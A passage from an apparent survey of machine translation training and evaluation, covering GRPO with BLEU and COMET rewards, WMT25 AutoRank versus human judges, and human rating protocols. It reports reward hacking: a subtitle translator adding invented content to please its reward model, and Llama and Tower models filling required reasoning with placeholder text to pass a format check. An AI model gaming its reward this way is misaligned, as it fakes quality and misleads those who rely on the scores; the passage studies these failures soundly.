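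Good human translations make bad training examples, probably in part because they differ from machine translations in many ways besides quality, and CPO pushes the system away from everything typical of the rejected text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggested that a single system's translations resemble each other more, which would limit such side effects. When they sampled 50 translations per sentence from ALMA and chose the pairs carefully, xCOMET-QE reached 92.9 and chrF was 49.1, close to its original value. Rejected translations worked best when they scored only about 10% below the system's normal output, and preferred ones when they scored about 5% above it.

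The researchers acknowledged that they had no human evaluation. Their results show when the metrics disagree, but a lower chrF score does not necessarily mean a worse translation.

### BLEU as an anchor

By 2025, researchers were training language models to translate with methods developed for mathematical reasoning. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several translations of a sentence and gives translation i the advantage

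Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

It then makes translations with positive advantages more probable and those with negative ones less probable, and limits the size of each update. Subtracting the mean works like the baseline in REINFORCE. Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making the system learn as much from tiny differences in metric scores, which may be errors of the metric, as from large ones. For example, scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0.

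*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on 13,130 sentence pairs between English and Chinese. The reward was BLEU, CometKiwi or the sum of the two. The model had to write out its reasoning before each translation, and output in the wrong format received a fixed penalty. The table shows English-to-Chinese results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

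| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU and CometKiwi | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Training with CometKiwi alone as the reward lowered BLEU by eight points. Adding BLEU to the reward reversed the drop and kept most of the improvement in the learned metrics. The combined reward produced a slightly higher BLEU score than training with BLEU alone.

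It is less clear which version translates best. With CometKiwi as the reward, this fairly small model scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on both learned metrics. Part of this improvement may be real, but CometKiwi was the reward and XCOMET is closely related to it. Feng and colleagues treated XCOMET as an independent check and used no human raters. The starting model also mattered. For a weaker model with 3 billion parameters, the CometKiwi reward raised BLEU from 15.9 to 24.3, presumably because the model still made many obvious errors that training with CometKiwi could correct.

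Llama and Tower models often filled the reasoning section with placeholder text, which passed the automated check for the format reward. This may have done little harm to translation quality, because training Qwen without any reasoning gave nearly the same translation scores.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, found a similar conflict on 20,000 sentence pairs from fields such as law, medicine and fiction. When they rewarded COMET or CometKiwi alone, BLEU fell rapidly during training. They attributed this to vague paraphrases and copied source words. Copying source words would be a clear failure, but the fall in BLEU doesn't show how often it happened. To fix the problem, they added BLEU to the COMET reward, and BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi then all rose together.

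Ye and colleagues' main quality score, the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, was 66.3 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 66.1 for GPT-5 on the kinds of text used in training. Two of the three metrics were also in the reward, so this small lead is weak evidence of which model translates better. They also had a language model sort translation errors into MQM categories, and style errors made up a smaller share for their 14-billion-parameter model than for the others. However, the shares for each model add up to 100%, so they don't show whether it made fewer errors overall.

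### Retraining the reward model

Developers at the video company Bilibili ran into reward hacking with a reward model they had trained themselves. *RIVAL* describes how they trained a large language model to tell GPT-4o's English translations of Chinese subtitles from those of Qwen2.5-7B, the translator they wanted to improve. It chose correctly 99.5% of the time, and they then used it as the reward model for GRPO.

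The reward rose steadily, but the translator began to add content that was not in the source. According to GPT-4o, the translations first moved closer to GPT-4o's own and then further away. The reward model had learned to recognise only the original translator's mistakes, so its high accuracy on the old output did not help with the new kinds of error that appeared as training changed the translator.

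The developers therefore alternated between training the translator and training the reward model. After each round of GRPO, they collected the translator's latest output and trained the reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations over it. They also kept some older examples so that the reward model would still penalize earlier mistakes. MERT similarly brings in new bad translations by decoding repeatedly.

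| Subtitle translator | Accuracy, rated by GPT-4o | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Likelihood training on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, original reward model | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained once | 3.28 | 66.3 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained twice | 3.06 | 66.5 |

The first retraining helped a great deal, but after the second, GPT-4o's ratings fell while CometKiwi scores kept rising. GPT-4o also generated the translations the system was trained to imitate, and it rated them 3.99. Its ratings may therefore partly measure how closely a translation resembles GPT-4o's style.

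To keep training from going wrong, the developers had the reward model predict BLEU scores as well. They used predicted scores rather than BLEU itself because reference translations can contain errors and because the reward model can then score text that has no reference. In tests on English-to-Chinese translation with WMT data, BLEU fell from 31.5 to 30.1 after three rounds without the BLEU prediction. With it, BLEU rose to 39.4, and CometKiwi was slightly higher than without it (72.6 against 71.9). Ordinary likelihood training, a much simpler method, had already reached 38.8 and 71.4, so the whole procedure added only about one point on each metric.

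The repaired reinforcement learning reduced translation quality less than likelihood training did for languages outside the training data. For English to German, BLEU fell from 27.2 to 25.3 with reinforcement learning and to 22.2 with likelihood training.

### Which repairs work

The evidence is strongest for language and length checks. They take little compute, need no reference translations and prevent failures that are clearly errors rather than differences in style. But they only catch problems that developers already know to look for. A fluent translation with the wrong number passes both checks, and because COMET is insensitive to such errors, training on it does little to discourage them.

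A BLEU anchor covers more kinds of error, because inventing content or changing a name usually loses matches with the reference. But it needs a reference for every training sentence, so it can't be used where QE rewards are most useful. It also favours the reference's wording over equally good alternatives. Professional translators have preferred systems with lower BLEU scores, both after back-translation and after MBR decoding with BLEURT, so an anchor strong enough to stop reward hacking may also prevent some real improvements. Likelihood training alongside the reward has much the same advantages and drawbacks, because it also moves the system's output closer to the references.

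Combining learned metrics avoids this pull only if the metrics do not share the same flaw. Human raters have confirmed that a varied ensemble improves translations when it is used to choose among finished candidates. The evidence for using ensembles as a training reward comes from other metrics, not human raters. Training is also a harder test, because it can keep searching until it finds an output that all the metrics in the ensemble overrate.

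Retraining the reward model can, in principle, deal with errors that nobody predicted, because the model learns from whatever the translation system currently produces. But it needs better translations to compare with the system's output, and the system can at best learn to match them. If GPT-4o supplies those translations and misunderstands a slang expression, the reward model will learn to prefer the misunderstanding.

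Few of these experiments asked people to compare translations.

| Study | Repair | Judges of the final translations |
|---|---|---|
| *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* | Likelihood loss or several metrics | Other metrics |
| He and colleagues | Language and length checks | Metrics and professional translators |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | The system's own translations as pairs | Metrics |
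| Feng and colleagues | BLEU in the reward | Metrics |
| *RIVAL* | Retraining and predicted BLEU | GPT-4o and metrics |
| *Mending the Holes* | Language check and word matching | Metrics, Gemini and human annotators |
| Ye and colleagues | BLEU in the reward | Metrics, with expert comments on ten examples |

Translators in He et al.'s study compared LLaMA-2's translations from before and after training with the checks. They judged the trained model's translation better or equally good for 92.5% of English-to-Chinese sentences and 87.3% of Chinese-to-English ones. The comparison can't show how much the checks contributed, because training without them had raised LLaMA-2's average BLEURT score on well-resourced languages almost as much as training with them.

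For *Mending the Holes*, annotators compared LLaMAX3 with its retrained version. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the retrained version 42% of the time and the original 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The repairs clearly mattered here, since the same model trained on MetricX alone produced over 90% of its translations in the wrong language. The method also raised the xCOMET score of TranslateGemma, Google's open translation model, from 63.2 to 66.1 and its BLEU score from 16.0 to 17.0, but the human test did not include that model.

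## Human evaluation as the check on optimised systems

Each year, human judges in WMT's general translation task evaluate systems on new texts. Most experiments with metric rewards lacked both. The organisers also publish automatic scores for the same systems, so anyone can see which ones the metrics overrate.

For the 2025 task, the organisers collected fresh material, including news from February and an amateur story that appeared online in April. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Thirty-six teams submitted translations, and the organisers added 24 language models and online services. They could not afford judges for all 60 systems in every translation direction, so they used an automatic score called AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate.

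AutoRank combines five evaluators: the learned metrics CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, and GEMBA prompts run on two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A. For each evaluator, a system with score x gets

z = (x − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

Using the 25th percentile prevents one very poor system from shrinking the differences between the other systems' scores. The organisers average the five values and rescale them so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems. In each translation direction, human judges rate the eight best "constrained" systems (open models with at most 20 billion parameters) and then the best of the remaining systems, for a total of about 18. The automatic result is final for the systems that judges don't rate.

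The metrics therefore determine which systems human judges evaluate. In English to Egyptian Arabic, the language model Command A took the last of the 18 places in the human evaluation, and judges then ranked it second among the machine systems.

Before the human results were ready, the organisers released the automatic scores to help teams write their papers. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that these scores "may exhibit a bias toward systems that employ re-ranking techniques", such as QE reranking and MBR decoding. They had included GEMBA partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had used GEMBA as a training reward.

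### Which systems moved in 2025

One of those teams used GRPO to train Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters. The rewards were GEMBA, run on DeepSeek V3, and a large version of XCOMET. The system came first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 directions that had human judges, but the judges' scores put it in the leading group in only two, Italian and Korean. It was second in Russian and Czech, between 8th and 12th in Japanese, and between 11th and 16th in Egyptian Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group in 14 directions.

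The separate scores show how AutoRank went wrong. MetricX scores are negative here, so higher is better in every row.

| Evaluator | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
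| GEMBA, Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| GEMBA, GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Human judges | 3.2 | 60.6 | 87.1 | 88.7 |

In both directions, the three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, while the two language models and the human judges scored Gemini higher. AutoRank weights all five automatic evaluators equally, so the three metrics outweighed the two language models. The problem in Arabic was probably that many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect. GEMBA's prompt names the target language, but both language models still gave about 75 points to output that people scored at 3.

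Shy-hunyuan-MT was nonetheless a good system, although its automatic scores overstated how good. It beat every other constrained system in ten translation directions, and in most of those it also beat several much larger models.

The next table uses the published scores to rank the machine systems that judges rated, once by AutoRank and once by human score, and averages the change in position. It leaves out Bhojpuri and Maasai, where AutoRank used only chrF++, and Egyptian Arabic, where dialect dominated the results.

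| System | Use of metrics | Directions | Average change under human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolu | MBR | 10 | Down 3.7 places |
| Laniqo | MBR and QE | 11 | Down 3.5 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Rewards | 13 | Down 2.5 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | 13 | Down 2.4 |
| UvA-MT | None listed | 12 | Down 2.3 |
| Wenyiil | MBR and QE | 10 | Up 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None known | 13 | Up 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | None known | 11 | Up 1.9 |
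| Algharb | MBR and QE | 10 | Up 2.2 |
| Claude 4 | None known | 13 | Up 4.1 |

In2x, another system with MBR decoding, had the largest fall in any one of these directions, from second to twelfth in English to Japanese. The general language models all rose, which is consistent with the organisers' warning. But Algharb also rose, despite using both MBR decoding and QE, and UvA-MT fell, although neither was listed for it. Including Egyptian Arabic would turn Wenyiil's small rise into a small fall.

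Metric use therefore explains only part of the changes in rank. The systems also differ in their base models, size and training data, and in whether they follow instructions about dialect or script. A system in first place can only stay there or fall, which accounts for some of Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop. To isolate the effect of a metric, a team would have to submit the same system with and without it. The same limitation applies to 2024, when COMET overrated Tower-v2, which used COMET but differed from its rivals in other ways too.

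### What the ratings cost and how well they separate systems

Judges used error span annotation (ESA) in 14 of the 16 directions and MQM in the other two. The ESA judges produced about 106,000 ratings, roughly 400 per system and direction. At the average times that Kocmi and colleagues reported, these ratings would have taken some 2,100 hours, compared with 330 for the 2007 campaign.

The organisers compare systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of the difference between two systems on each segment. The best machine system was significantly better than all the others in 11 of the 16 directions. In English to Ukrainian, the top three scored 90.3, 90.0 and 89.5, with no significant difference between them. Average scores can be misleading. In English to Chinese, Algharb led Shy-hunyuan-MT by only 0.2 points, yet the difference was significant,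 which can happen when one system is slightly better on many segments and much worse on a few.

WMT26 (2026) announced that it would drop the preliminary automatic ranking and have people judge every system except obviously broken ones. To make this feasible, the organisers planned to collect fewer and fewer ratings for systems that were doing badly.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, studied several ways to divide ratings among systems as results come in. All of them start by rating every system on a few texts. Under one simple rule, a system's chance of receiving the next rating is then proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With 18 systems, the leader would receive about 29% of new ratings and the last system less than 2%. In simulations on WMT data, such methods ranked the top systems more accurately than an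 even split of the same budget.

The savings carry a risk, because a good system whose first ratings are low by chance gets few further ratings to correct its average. If the hardest texts come first, a system that drops out early also has a lower average than its quality warrants. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this with a model in which each rating is the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and noise, and use it to fill in the missing ratings.

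### Several translations on one screen

The 2026 judges also used a new protocol, contrastive ESA, which puts several translations of the same document side by side. They mark errors in each translation and score it in steps of five points, with a written description for each part of the scale. A score of 85 or more, for example, means the text needs little or no proofreading.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on 97 English-to-Japanese segments from the 2025 task. Professional translators rated nine machine translations and one human translation, some of them more than once to measure consistency.

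| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two judges (points) | Gap between one judge's two ratings | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Judges needed 31% less time with three translations on screen than with one, and they agreed with each other slightly better. They also marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations, although the researchers had expected that finding an error in one translation would help judges notice it in the next. The judges may have missed some errors, or they may have stopped marking harmless differences as errors. Nobody had an independent list of the real errors, so the researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

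Showing raters several translations together can also bias their scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation's position on the screen and its similarity to the others had almost no effect. Systems did score consistently but very slightly lower when shown beside a stronger translation. They considered the practical impact negligible. This effect could matter more if a campaign concentrates on the leading systems, because those systems would then mostly appear next to each other.

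### How far to trust the judges

Human judges can rate only a small sample. In 2025 they covered 16 of the task's 31 translation directions and about half of the test text in each. The organisers chose the segments on which the systems' translations differed most. All the English literary text came from two chapters of one story.

Agreement between judges varied widely by language. On segments that every judge for a language rated, the average correlation between two judges was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Judges agree more easily when some systems fail completely, as they did in Arabic, than when most are good. Kocmi and colleagues list only one judge each for Czech to German and English to Czech, so those rankings could reflect one person's taste. The organisers had also dropped the usual checks for careless judges; they considered such checks expensive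 and unreliable.

For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, human evaluation seems to have failed. The professional reference translation scored 9.6 out of 100, just behind Gemini's 9.8, and the correlation between judges was 0.17. Either the reference was very poor or the judges applied standards that no translation could meet, and in both cases the scores are a poor basis for ranking systems.

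Even for Japanese, where good translators are easy to find, the ranking of the best translations is not stable. In the official 2025 results, the human translation clearly came first, with 89.2 to Gemini's 85.8. In the contrastive ESA study, it came fifth when judges saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. The study used different judges and left out the literary text, so several things could explain the change. Still, a claim based on one such campaign that a system has overtaken human translators needs confirmation from a second.

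Serbian is the best-documented case of biased scores. The task asked for Cyrillic script, but several systems used the Latin alphabet, which Serbian speakers read just as easily. Some judges marked every word of these translations as an error, and their scores ranged from 10 to 90. They also overlooked words that do not exist in Serbian. When a researcher with translation experience re-annotated 40 documents, Gemini still ranked first. UvA-MT, which had written almost entirely in Latin script, was about as good as two systems ranked far above it, so part of its fall in the earlier table was due to the judges.

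The same researcher marked passages that were unusually natural and idiomatic. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most (5.7% of its words), followed by the human translation with about 4%. ESA cannot record such passages, so a dull translation without errors can outscore a lively one with a few errors. This may be why literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, although they were also exempt from the selection for difficulty.

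As systems improve, judges have fewer errors to find. For most segments, at least one system scored 90 or more, though even the best single system often scored lower. Testing on harder texts postpones this problem. Having software mark likely errors in advance could save judges time, but it would also make them less independent. If the software misses wrong numbers, as COMET tends to, a judge who relies on its marks may miss them too.

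Developers could in principle learn to exploit these habits, for example by preferring safe, literal wording. None of these studies reports a team doing so deliberately. It would be difficult because a training algorithm needs many thousands of scores, and a team gets human scores only once a year, after it has submitted its translations of unseen texts. The danger grows if developers train a reward model on past WMT ratings, since the model can learn the judges' biases and then supply as many scores as the algorithm needs.

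### When there are no judges

Even teams that enter WMT have to write their papers before the human evaluation results are available. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) therefore reports scores from a language model, which gave separate ratings from 1 to 5 for translation quality and instruction following. The developers instructed the model to judge the output against the source and not to penalise legitimate differences from the reference.

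Tencent did much the same for *Hy-MT3*. Its main score is the average of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, and it adds GEMBA, run on a third model, as a check. The two scores differ in particular on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself. Among models that reason before they translate, it came first on the main score, with 94.1 to the runner-up's 92.1, but only fourth on GEMBA. It may be better at what Tencent's criteria cover, but it was also one of the judges, and a model may overrate translations that resemble what it would have written. Tencent did use people to evaluate game translation, where one broken formatting tag can crash the program.

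Language-model judges can also be biased towards certain styles. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that ranked machine translations corrected by people far above translations that people had written from scratch. The corrected versions may have been more polished, but the developers also considered the possibility that the judge favours translations close to the structure of the source and penalises freer ones.

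Developers have also started to build these judges into their systems. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidate translations in pairs and kept the one with the most votes. This is best-of-N selection with a different judge. A team that evaluates such a system with another language model faces the problem that Kovacs and colleagues found with learned metrics, where a gain also appeared on a seemingly independent metric but human raters could not see it.
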